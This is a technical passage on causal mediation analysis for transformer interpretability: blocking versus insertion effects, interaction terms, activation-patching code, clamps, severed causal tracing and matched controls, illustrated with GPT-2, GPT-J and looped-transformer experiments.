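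$$\text{share of mediator} + \text{share of bypass} = 1 + \frac{\text{interaction}}{\text{source effect}}.$$

In the mixed case, the two routes' shares are 60 and 70 per cent, which sum to 130 per cent. The shares sum to 0 per cent when either route alone is enough, and to 200 per cent when both are required. They sum to 100 per cent only if the interaction is zero.

Shares can also add up to more than 100 per cent when one state affects the answer through another. Suppose the source affects state B, B affects state C, and only C affects the answer directly. Resetting B removes the whole effect, and so does resetting C, so the shares again add up to 200 per cent. There is no bypass for either state to interact with, and each share is correct by itself, but adding them counts the same signal twice. For the same reason, it makes no sense to add up the blocking effects of one token position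 over successive layers. The residual stream carries much of the same content from each layer to the next, so every reset may remove the same signal.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mismatch in GPT-2 small. They treated the whole prompt as the source and single components as the mediators, such as the attention heads that run in parallel within each attention layer. One task was indirect object identification, where the model should favour "Mary" after a prompt like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". They paired each prompt with a version that had all its names replaced, and used the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one as the score.

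Earlier research had identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task. Resetting those heads to their values from the other prompt lowered the score by 4.75, and resetting the remaining 118 lowered it by 1.44. Resetting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, so the two groups' separate effects are 129 and 39 per cent of the combined effect. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is reset, so resetting them as well raises the score by 1.08.

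In another task, the model was given a sentence about an event that began in a certain year and had to complete it with a later year. The mediators were two MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced their outputs with averages over prompts whose starting year ended in 01. Replacing one MLP's output lowered the score by 0.374 and replacing the other's lowered it by 0.517, but replacing both lowered it by 1.107. The separate drops are 34 and 47 per cent of the joint drop, and together they account for only about 80 per cent of it. Each MLP partly makes up for the loss of the other, so single resets understate how much the two matter together.

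Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of resetting any set of components is the sum of their separate blocking effects plus a cross-interaction term for every subset of two or more. There is one such term for two components and 1,013 for ten. Single resets therefore seldom predict the effect of a joint reset, so an experimenter who wants to know what a group of states does should reset the whole group.

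Dividing each share by the sum of the shares makes them add up to 100 per cent, but it does not solve the problem. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* discusses an earlier method that expressed each path's effect as a proportion of the sum of all the paths' effects. That sum generally differs from the total effect, so the proportions are not shares of the total effect.

### Which value to insert in run 5

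The mediator's value for run 5 must come from run 2, in which the experimenter restored only the source. Copying it from the donor run instead is ordinary activation patching, which can give a different result because the donor value may hold information that reached the mediator without passing through the source.

This can mislead in the fork from the first section, where the source and the mediator each get the information directly from the input. Suppose either signal is enough for the answer. Restoring the source does not change the mediator, so the vector saved in run 2 equals the one from run 1. Inserting it has no effect, and Y(0,1) is 0. The donor's mediator value, however, contains the mediator's own copy of the information, so inserting that value fully restores the answer.

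| Graph | Y(0,0) | Y(1,0) | Y(1,1) | Y(0,1), value from run 2 | Result with donor value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, mediator receives nothing from the source | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mediator receives the signal, but a bypass also suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A study that reports only the blocking effect and a donor patch of the mediator cannot distinguish these two graphs, because both would produce the same results. It would also need to measure whether restoring the source gives the mediator a value that can change the answer. The published curves and resets of the chart-reading study do not include this measurement, because its single-location curves use values from the original chart. Its blocking effects therefore cannot be divided into insertion and interaction.

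The donor value is correct when the restored states include every state that differs between the two runs at the source layer, because all later layers then repeat the donor run exactly and run 2 gives the mediator its donor value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues can therefore use donor values in their experiments, where the whole prompt is the source. When the source is only part of the input, the experimenter can compare the mediator's vector in run 2 with its vector in the donor run. If they differ noticeably, the donor patch does not measure the insertion effect.

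For the same reason, repeating the test in the opposite direction on the donor's input may not supply the missing cell. That experiment starts from the unpatched donor run instead of run 2, and the two runs may differ in many states besides the source and the mediator.

### The names in mediation theory

Statisticians worked out most of these quantities for studies of people. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001), Pearl notes that an experimenter can block an indirect path by holding the variables along it constant, but cannot block a direct path that way. He instead sets the mediator to the level it would have had under the other treatment. The remaining direct effect is his *natural direct effect*, the effect of treatment when each person's mediator stays at its untreated level. The insertion effect is his *natural indirect effect*, the effect of giving each untreated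 person the mediator level that treatment would have produced.

Pearl contrasts the natural direct effect with a *controlled* one, in which the experimenter fixes the mediator at a chosen level for everybody. He imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when a drug gives him a headache, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on him is zero, because he would take no aspirin without the drug, but its controlled direct effect is nonzero when aspirin is fixed at an ordinary dose. Overwriting a transformer state with zeros or with an average over many prompts is closer to the controlled version, because the inserted value does not come from the same input without the intervention. The effect that remains can therefore differ from the one that remains after a reset.

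Pearl's paper also includes the blocking effect but doesn't name it. He proves that the total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. The blocking effect is therefore the negative of that indirect effect. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effects, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

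Other authors use "natural indirect effect" to mean the blocking effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues adopt this usage from VanderWeele, and *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) defines the term in the same way. James Robins and Sander Greenland called the insertion effect the *pure indirect effect* in 1992. VanderWeele's *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (2013) showed that what researchers often take for an indirect effect splits into the pure indirect effect and a mediated interaction.

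| Quantity | Pearl | VanderWeele; Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source effect | total effect | total effect |
| Remaining direct effect | natural direct effect | pure direct effect |
| Insertion effect | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect |
| Blocking effect | natural indirect effect of the reverse change, sign changed | natural indirect effect |
| Interaction | no separate name | mediated interaction |

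In the mixed case above, the "natural indirect effect" is therefore 0.3 by Pearl's definition and 0.6 by VanderWeele's. Readers can tell which definition a paper uses by checking whether the source keeps its original or changed value while the mediator varies. A blocking test restores the source in both runs.

### The recanting witness

In studies of people, some of these cells cannot be computed even from perfect experiments. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the example of AZT, a drug for AIDS patients. In the paper's model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. With AZT as the source and antibiotics as the mediator, Y(1,0) is what survival would be if patients took AZT but took antibiotics only as they would have without it.

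For its direct effect on survival, pneumonia must now take the value it would have had if the patient had taken AZT, but for its effect on the use of antibiotics, it must take the value it would have had if the patient had not. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness*, by analogy with a witness who changes their story. Formally, a recanting witness lies on a path whose effect the researcher wants to keep, and also has a second path to the outcome that the researcher wants to block.

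They prove that no combination of ordinary experiments determines such an effect in general. Their proof compares two models that all experiments would find identical. In terms of patients, imagine two populations, each with three equally common types of people:

| Type | Population 1: condition without → with treatment | Population 2: condition without → with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | absent → present | present → present |
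| 2 | present → absent | present → absent |
| 3 | present → absent | absent → absent |

In both populations, two thirds of the people have the condition without treatment and one third have it with treatment, so every trial gives the same percentages. But the treatment changes the condition of everyone in the first population and of only one person in three in the second. An effect that depends on each person's condition both with and without treatment can therefore differ between the populations, but a trial can't show the difference because it observes each person either with or without treatment, never both.

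Later work on human studies still treats the recanting witness as a special case. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) proves that, under a standard causal model, two rival theories of mediation remain closely linked unless such a witness is present. In transformers, however, recanting witnesses are normal. Suppose the source is at position 5 after layer 10, and the mediator is at position 20 after layer 14. If attention in layer 13 copies information from position 5 to position 20, the state at position 5 after layer 12 is a recanting witness, because it feeds the mediator and also remains available to other positions in later layers.

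The residual stream makes this hard to avoid, because the content the mediator read normally also stays in the source's own column. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that every individual head or MLP also has a bypass, since the vector it reads continues past it unchanged through a skip connection. When the mediator is the whole state at a position, the reset overwrites that vector too, and the bypass at that layer consists of the states at other positions.

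An experimenter can nevertheless measure all four cells in a transformer, because the same input can go through the model with and without the restoration. In run 3, position 5 keeps its restored content for every later computation that uses it, while position 20 has the value the model computed from the unrestored content. In run 5, position 5 has its unrestored content and position 20 has the value computed from the restored content. The two combinations can still give different indirect effects, even without a recanting witness. This only takes a mediator and a bypass whose effects on the outcome do not add, as in the example of the drug and the proteins.

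### What determines the size of the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the mediator's vector and δ_B the change in its bypass. Let Ψ be the score as a function of the residual stream to which both contribute. Then

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B, \qquad |\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2 \Psi\|.$$

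Here H̄ is the average of the second derivatives of Ψ, which measure its curvature, over the region between the four runs. The bound on the right is the greatest curvature in that region multiplied by the sizes of the two changes.

The interaction is the blocking effect minus the insertion effect. Both effects are the change in the score as the mediator moves from its old value to its new one, with the bypass changed for the blocking effect and unchanged for the insertion effect. Each effect is the integral of the score's slope along the mediator's move, so the interaction is the integral of the difference between the two slopes. That difference is itself an integral of the second derivative along the bypass's move, which leads to the formula.

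The formula applies to a head or MLP that adds its output to the residual stream. The same two integrations also work when the mediator is a whole state. The bypass then consists of the other states at that layer, and the second derivatives measure how the slope with respect to the mediator changes as those states change.

The interaction can shrink faster than the insertion effect as the changes get smaller. For example, the score might be m + b + mb, where m is the mediator and b is the bypass, both starting at 0. If each rises to 1, the cells are 0, 1, 1 and 3, so the insertion effect and the interaction are both 1. If each rises only to 0.1, the insertion effect is 0.1, ten times smaller, and the interaction is 0.01, a hundred times smaller.

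In a real model, the sources of curvature include the attention weights, the non-linear functions inside the MLPs and the rescaling of vectors before each step. Calculating the maximum curvature over a region in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions would be far harder than doing run 5, which gives the interaction exactly. So the bound is more useful for understanding when to expect a large interaction than for estimating one.

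### How much it matters in practice

To see whether the choice between the two indirect effects matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by each effect. They computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task and change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
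| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year, starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year, starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They conclude that agreement is higher when the two prompts are more similar in meaning. The most convincing evidence comes from the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where replacing all the names instead of swapping them lowered the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509 with the model and task unchanged. The number of changed words would be a poor guide, however, since the starting-year edit alters only two digits and its correlations are among the lowest. The formula depends on how far the edit moves the activations, and a small change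 to the text can move them a long way.

A rank correlation over all heads is also a rough measure. Many heads have effects close to zero, and small differences among them can reorder much of the list without affecting any interesting conclusion. The results for single heads are more informative. These come from the indirect object task with all names replaced, in logit-difference units:

| Head in GPT-2 small | Insertion | Blocking | Interaction |
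|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| Layer 11, head 10 | −0.849 | −0.828 | 0.021 |

Head 9 in layer 9 helps copy the right name to the output, and it has the largest insertion effect of all 144 heads. It ranks only twelfth by blocking effect, which resembles the case where either route suffices. Backup heads, which can take over when others fail, are one possible source of this redundancy. For head 6 in layer 9, the two effects have opposite signs. Inserting its value helps the right answer, but so does resetting it in the intact run. Head 5 in layer 5 ranks higher by blocking effect than by insertion effect. It helps detect that a name occurs twice, which has almost no effect unless the rest of the model can use the information. For head 10 in layer 11, the two effects nearly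 agree, so either measure would do.

### When the interaction can be neglected

The interaction is zero if restoring the source leaves either the mediator or the bypass unchanged, or if their effects on the score are additive over the range between the four runs. Experimenters can check the first condition from saved activations, but they need evidence for the second. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from written programs to test interpretability methods. These models keep each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream. Good performance on them therefore shows little about how a method handles interaction.

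Choosing two inputs that are close together usually makes the interaction smaller, but it can hide parts of the mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names instead of replacing them, the two rankings of heads nearly matched, but head 5 in layer 5 and three other heads of the same type fell out of the top 26. Head 5 had ranked second by blocking effect when all names were replaced. Both prompts still repeat a name after a swap, so comparing them reveals much less about the heads that detect the repetition.

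Running the extra pass is safer than relying on similar inputs. For each question i, the experimenter computes

$$I_i = Y_i(1,1) - Y_i(1,0) - Y_i(0,1) + Y_i(0,0)$$

and forms a confidence interval with the same paired bootstrap as for the blocking effect. If the blocking effect is 0.50 and the interval for the interaction runs from −0.02 to 0.03, the insertion effect is also about 0.50, and the choice between the two hardly matters. An interval from −0.30 to 0.30 also contains zero, but it leaves the split almost entirely open. The values for individual questions deserve a look as well, since positive interactions on some can cancel negative ones on others.

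A study should report a large interaction instead of trying to remove it. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, object to the habit of treating interaction as a statistical nuisance and argue that it can be informative in medicine. In a transformer, a positive interaction suggests that the mediator's new value depends partly on the bypass for its effect, and a negative one suggests that the two partly duplicate each other. Neither sign identifies the mechanism. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive interactions both in heads that help the model only when other heads are active and in heads that push it towards the wrong name.

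## Carrying out the reset

A blocking test needs one pass on the donor input and several on the receiver input. In the pseudocode below, the experimenter restores the source after layer `a` and resets the candidate mediator after a higher layer, `b`.

```
function RUN(input, edits):
    h = embed(input)
    for layer = 1 to L:
        h = block[layer](h)            # recomputes every position
        apply edits[layer] to h        # overwrite the chosen positions
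        saved[layer] = copy(h)
    return score(h), saved

M_donor, donor = RUN(donor_input,    no edits)
M_1,     base  = RUN(receiver_input, no edits)

restore = after layer a: source positions    <- donor[a]
reset   = after layer b: candidate positions <- base[b]

M_2 = RUN(receiver_input, restore)
M_3 = RUN(receiver_input, restore + reset)

blocking effect = (M_2 - M_3) / (M_donor - M_1)

# both of these must return M_1
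RUN(receiver_input, reset)
RUN(receiver_input, restore + reset of every position after layer b)
```

The layers above `b` recompute their outputs from the edited states. Run 3 therefore gives the answer the model would have produced if the restoration had left the candidate unchanged at that one layer.

### Hooks and stored keys

Most experimenters use hooks instead of rewriting the model's main loop. A hook is a function that the software calls when a chosen layer finishes, and it can replace that layer's output. Hooks run in layer order, so the restoration automatically comes before the reset. Within one layer, the order matters only if two hooks write to the same position, because the later one overwrites the earlier one. A hook that saves a state should copy it, because some software keeps only a reference to the memory, and a later edit would then silently change the saved baseline.

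Stored keys and values cause errors that are harder to notice. Attention reads two vectors from each position, a key that helps set the attention weight and a value that supplies the content. During text generation, the software usually caches these vectors to avoid reprocessing the prompt for every new token. If the experimenter edits a state but the answer tokens read keys and values from an older run, they read the state as it was before the edit. A cache from run 1 makes restoring the source seem to do little, while a cache from run 2 makes the reset seem to do little and the blocking effect come out too small. It is safest to switch the cache off and pass the prompt and answer through the model together in every run. This is easy when the experimenter knows the answer tokens in advance, as with the score in the chart-reading study.

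### What to write into the candidate

The pseudocode overwrites the candidate with its value from run 1. Other experiments use zeros, the candidate's average over a dataset, or its value from an unrelated prompt. These values also remove whatever the source added to the candidate, but they remove or replace other content too.

Suppose that restoring the source raises R from 0 to 0.80 and doesn't affect the candidate at all, so that the true blocking effect is zero. Suppose also that the candidate holds something useful for the answer, and that its contribution simply adds to the source's. The invented results might look like this:

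| Value written into the candidate | R, source not restored | R, source restored | Apparent blocking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own value from run 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Zeros | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Dataset mean | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| State from another prompt | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Only the value from run 1 gives the right answer, because it is the only one that leaves R unchanged when the source is not restored (middle column). Resetting the candidate to zeros lowers R by 0.20 in both columns, so the apparent blocking effect is just the damage from removing the candidate's ordinary content.

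An experimenter who has only results with zeros or means can subtract the drop without restoration from the drop with restoration. In the example, this gives 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, as it should. In general, it gives the amount by which the source effect shrinks when the candidate is fixed at the chosen value, which can depend on that value. Zeros and means are better suited to testing whether the model needs the state at all.

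### Two checks on the code

Resetting the candidate without restoring the source is a way to test the code, because it must reproduce the baseline score, apart from rounding error. If the score changes by more than that, the hook may be writing at the wrong layer, or the saved value may belong to another prompt or another item in the batch.

A hook that never fires also passes this check, because it leaves the baseline unchanged. To catch that mistake, the experimenter restores the source and resets every position after layer `b`. R must then return to 0.

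This works because every route from the source to the answer crosses layer `b`. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a set of states a complete cut. They prove that copying all the states of one layer from one run into another moves the score by exactly as much as changing the whole input. A learned part of a complete cut can move it further. Their proof requires the two inputs to have the same length, positions and padding, and each layer must read only the previous layer's states. In the check on a blocking test, both runs process the receiver's input, so length, positions and padding match.

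Resetting a single position normally blocks only some of the paths through a layer. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, two versions of a movie review differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 of a small Qwen model moves the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word's state is unchanged.

If the answer has several tokens, "every position" includes the answer tokens that the experimenter feeds to the model. Those positions attend to the prompt in all the layers below `b`. If the reset leaves them out, part of the source effect survives and the check fails only because the reset was incomplete.

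Neither check detects whether the wrong candidate was chosen. If an indexing error puts the reset one token to the left of the series name, the reset will work properly but apply to the wrong word. Printing the text of the selected tokens is the simplest protection.

### Which states can be mediators

The architecture rules out many candidate mediators before the model is run. Each position attends only to itself and positions to its left, so a source at position p after layer `a` can change only states in higher layers, at position p or to its right.

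A mediator must also be able to affect the answer. The model computes the next token from the top-layer state at the last position, so the other top-layer states cannot affect it. For example, in a 28-layer model with a 40-token prompt and a source at position 5 after layer 10, the possible mediators are the 36 × 17 = 612 states at positions 5 to 40 after layers 11 to 27, plus the state at position 40 after layer 28. That leaves 613 of the 1,120 states in the grid.

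The order of the prompt matters for the same reason. In the chart-reading study, the series name can pass on information from the legend only because the image comes before the question. If the question came first, the series name could not attend to the image, and resetting it would change nothing.

In some models, tokens in part of the input can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains small transformers to follow a table of rules, and the tokens in the table can all attend to one another. A mediator within such a block may therefore lie to the left of the source.

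The permitted states include those at the source's own position. Resetting that position a few layers above the restoration is a legitimate test, and it is useful for finding what an ordinary reset misses.

### Two leaks in a one-layer reset

Resetting the candidate at one layer can fail to block some of the information it passes on. Attention may already have copied information from the candidate to the answer position in a lower layer. It may also copy information from the source to the candidate again in a higher layer, restoring some of what the reset removed.

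A toy model with five layers and three positions shows how much this can matter. The experimenter restores the source, A, after layer 1. The candidate, B, reads A at layers 2 and 4. The answer position reads B at layers 3 and 5, and reads A directly at layer 5. The contributions of the four routes simply add up:

| Route | Contribution to R |
|---|---|
| B reads A at layer 2, answer position reads B at layer 3 | 0.30 |
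| B reads A at layer 2, answer position reads B at layer 5 | 0.25 |
| B reads A at layer 4, answer position reads B at layer 5 | 0.15 |
| Answer position reads A at layer 5 | 0.30 |

The routes through B contribute 0.70 in total, but resetting B after layer 3 lowers R by only 0.25. The reset comes too late to affect what the answer position read at layer 3, and B reads A again at layer 4, so the 0.15 contribution remains.

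A clamp closes the second of these gaps by resetting B after every layer from a given one onward. A clamp that starts after layer 3 blocks only 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, because the other 0.30 has already reached the answer position. A clamp that starts one layer earlier, after layer 2, blocks the full 0.70.

Resetting A and the answer position one at a time fills in the rest of the picture. Each entry in the middle three columns is the drop in R from resetting that position after that layer only:

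| Reset after layer | A | B | Answer position | Clamp on B from this layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The column for A shows how much of the effect the model has yet to read from the source positions. After layer 3, this is 0.45: the answer position will read 0.30 directly, and 0.15 will go through B. Of the other 0.55, B holds 0.25 and the answer position already has 0.30. Each row adds up to 1 because the three positions form a complete cut and the toy model has no interaction. In a real model, a row may not add up to 1, but resetting all the positions together must still remove the whole effect.

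The largest single-layer drop in B's column, 0.55, understates B's role here, while the sum of the column, 1.20, overstates it.

The blocked shares in the chart-reading study come from one-layer resets, so either leak could have lowered them. Niu and colleagues do not report resetting the legend entries and the last prompt token at the same layer, which would help explain the rest of the effect. A large drop at the legend would mean later layers still had to read much of the information from there, perhaps partly through the series name. A large drop at the last prompt token would mean the information had already reached that token.

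### How to clamp

The simplest choice is to start the clamp directly above the source. Starting lower than necessary doesn't change the result, because a candidate that the source hasn't reached yet already has its baseline value. In the toy model, a clamp that starts after layer 1 gives 0.70, the same as one that starts after layer 2. Starting directly above the source also avoids having to search for the best reset layer on pilot data. One-layer resets can still show when the information passes through.

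A clamp should not include the position where the model produces its answer, because clamping that position would block every route to a one-token answer.

Each layer needs its own reset value. The clamp writes `base[3]` after layer 3, `base[4]` after layer 4, and so on. Copying the vector from layer 3 into all the later layers would stop the candidate from developing as it does in the baseline run, and the check without restoration would fail.

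Zhou and colleagues held states fixed for a different purpose, but their work shows how much damage that mistake could do. They studied looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly, so each loop acts as a layer. Their models receive the rules of a simple machine and a sequence of 32 inputs, and must work out the machine's state and output after each input. The answer at position k first becomes correct at loop k.

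The researchers froze each position's vector at the loop where its answer appeared, by writing that vector back after every later loop. In models that otherwise kept their answers well, accuracy at the last position fell from 100 to 4.1 per cent. Each answer was correct when its vector was frozen, but later positions needed the updates that the frozen vectors no longer received. Freezing two loops later restored accuracy to 99.8 per cent.

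A clamp blocks everything that reaches the answer through B's position, including information that came from A through a third position. It therefore cannot show that B read A directly. To test that, the experimenter would have to cut individual attention links. The clamp also leaves the model with a mixture of baseline and restored states over many layers, which may never occur in normal use.

### Severed causal tracing

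An early version of the test clamped a type of component instead of a whole state. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. They first used causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", then restored one state at a time to its value from the run without noise.

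Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. They give the total effect as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points on average at layer 15, or about 47 per cent of the total. (An appendix puts the probability after this restoration at 15.0 per cent, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points.)

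Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention module had very little effect, so "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the correct answer's probability for MLP outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs. The difference suggested that the MLPs mattered more there, but the test measured only the effect of inserting those outputs and didn't show whether a restored state's effect depended on them.

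Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring a state while holding the MLP outputs at the same token at the values they had in the noisy run. Let h be the state at the subject token's position i, and let a and m be the outputs of attention and the MLP there. If they restore the state after layer l, the state after a higher layer k is then

$$h_i^{(k)} = h_{i,\text{clean}}^{(l)} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k}\left(a_i^{(j)} + m_{i,\text{noisy}}^{(j)}\right).$$

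The restored state stays in the residual stream and attention can still use it, but the MLPs cannot add anything based on it. Freezing the MLPs should make little difference if the state already holds the information needed for the answer, but it should remove the effect of the restoration if the MLPs still have to look up the fact.

States in the lowest layers lost their effect when the MLPs were frozen, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Meng and colleagues froze the attention outputs at that token instead and saw no such difference between lower and higher layers. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers are essential for recalling facts.

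The source is the restored subject state, and the candidate mediator is the set of later MLP outputs at the same token. The reset values come from the noisy run. Because the noise is random, that run must use the same noise as the run under test. Otherwise, the reset alone would change the score.

The number of frozen modules cannot by itself explain the transition seen when MLPs are frozen. A state near the bottom of the model has more than 40 MLPs above it to freeze, but a state near the top has only a few, so freezing would tend to matter less in higher layers anyway. The number of attention modules falls in the same way, yet freezing them produced no transition. However, this comparison covers only what the subject token receives through attention. The last token of the prompt could still attend to the subject, and it probably had to do so to produce the answer.

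Individual cases also differ from the average. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and restoring the last token, "Electric", did little. In such cases, a test that always uses the last subject token as its source has little effect to block.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on 501 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Freezing the MLPs opened a large gap between the two curves, which narrowed after layer 8. Freezing attention did not shift the curve, but restoring attention outputs in the earliest layers had a strong effect. These two attention findings are compatible because a restored state already includes what attention gathered in lower layers, and freezing can only affect attention above it. The early attention layers may well collect the parts of the subject's name before the MLPs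 use them.

### What later work made of the result

Both studies used their findings to decide where to edit the model. The first changed the weights of one MLP in GPT-2 XL, at layer 18, to make the model give a new answer about a subject. Edits at the last subject token worked best, and edits at middle layers carried over best to rephrased questions. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. The second study spread its edits over layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, where the gap was largest.

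*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that causal tracing does not indicate which layer to edit, and argues that tracing and editing answer different questions. If so, a successful edit does not add evidence that tracing found the right place. The paper still credits tracing with revealing the role of MLPs at the last subject token, and notes that edits work better at that token, on average, than at others.

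In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) applied the method, which they call "severed causal tracing", to judgments of whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" are plausible. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL were poor at this task at first, and tracing found no pattern. Clear patterns appeared only after the researchers trained the models on the task. Editing also worked better when they tried other tokens and used a different rule for choosing layers, instead of following the peak of the severed curve.

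More recent evidence suggests that the value of tracing for editing depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing scores with edit success across layers in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well in many layers with low tracing scores. In both models, two other ways of locating factual recall agreed closely with tracing, so the results cast more doubt on using the location to choose where to edit than on the location itself. A blocking effect similarly shows which states pass on an effect in the existing model, but not which weights would be best to change.

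### A reset that lets a signal in

In a second experiment on looped transformers, Zhou and colleagues used a reset to find out why a later position sometimes fails to respond to a changed source.

One experiment used pairs of inputs that put the machine in different states at position 16 but are identical afterwards. When the vector at position 16 was copied from one run into the other at loop 16, position 17 gave the answer that follows from the copied state in 94.6 per cent of 242 pairs, averaged over six models trained to give correct answers at every position. When the same vector was inserted four loops later, position 17 never gave that answer and kept its original one, which was correct for its own input.

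The failure could lie with either position. Perhaps the vector no longer worked among states from loop 20, or perhaps position 17 had settled on its answer and no longer took in anything new. To separate these explanations, the researchers also returned position 17 to the vector it had held at loop 16 of the same run. They then let the model run for one more loop and read the answer at position 17:

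| Position 16 at loop 20 | Position 17 at loop 20 | Answers that follow the other input |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0% |
| Other input's vector from loop 16 | Unchanged | 0% |
| Unchanged | Own vector from loop 16 | 26.2% |
| Other input's vector from loop 16 | Own vector from loop 16 | 94.6% |
| Other input's vector from loop 20 | Own vector from loop 16 | 26.3% |

The 26.2 per cent from the reset alone must be coincidence, because nothing from the other input enters that run. The two changes together restore nearly all of the original response. The interaction is 94.6 − 0 − 26.2 + 0 = 68.4 percentage points, and it was positive in each of the six models. So the vector from loop 16 still worked at loop 20, as long as position 17 was in a state that could use it.

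The last row shows that the reset does not make every source usable. The other input's vector from loop 20 still contained the correct state, which the model's output layer could decode in every pair. But inserting that vector along with the reset had almost the same effect as the reset alone.

Unlike the reset in a blocking test, this one takes its value from an earlier loop of the same run, so it changes the answer even when nothing else has changed. When both inputs in a pair led to the same machine state, the reset alone lowered accuracy from 100 to 25.1 per cent. The researchers checked their code separately by writing vectors back into the place and loop they came from, which left every prediction unchanged.

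The experiment covers one position, one further loop and small models trained on a single task. Zhou and colleagues also point out that replacing whole vectors cannot identify which part of position 17's state made the difference. Still, the result suggests that when restoring the source has no effect in a blocking test, the source may hold the right information at a layer where it no longer affects later positions. It is therefore worth restoring the source a few layers earlier before ruling it out.

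## Choosing matched controls

A reset can lower R even if the candidate does not pass on a signal. Overwriting any state at that layer might make the answer worse, or any change of that size to the candidate might do so. The source effect itself could be a general disturbance that any strong intervention at the source would cause. Experimenters test these explanations with matched controls, which resemble the original intervention in one respect and differ in another.

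| Control | What the experimenter does | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another position | Restores the source and resets a different state at the same layer | Any reset at this layer lowers R | Whether any change to the candidate would do the same |
| Random change at the candidate | Restores the source and moves the candidate equally far in a random direction | Any change of this size at this place lowers R | Whether other positions carry the signal too |
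| Random change at the source | Replaces the restoration with a random change of equal size | Any strong push at the source moves the answer | Whether the candidate passes the effect on |
| Equal token counts | Compares resets that overwrite the same number of tokens | Larger resets remove more | Whether place and direction matter |

For the random change at the candidate, let h₁ be the candidate's state in run 1 and h₂ its state in run 2. The reset adds the displacement r = h₁ − h₂, and the control adds a random vector r′ of the same length:

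$$\text{reset: } h_2 + r = h_1, \qquad \text{control: } h_2 + r', \quad \|r'\| = \|r\|.$$

Random changes of the same size to the same tokens are an important control because damage alone can look like partial blocking. In the chart-reading study, a disturbance that left the model indifferent between the two answers would bring R to about 0.5, and resetting the series name lowered Qwen's R from 0.967 to 0.541. Niu and colleagues compared this reset with resets at other positions, but not with random changes to the series name. Any change of that size to those tokens might therefore have had a similar effect.

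A random control matters less for their source restoration. Damage alone could raise R from 0 to about 0.5, but it would not normally favour the donor's exact answer enough to raise R to 0.91 or 0.97. The control would matter much more in a study with a source effect of 0.4.

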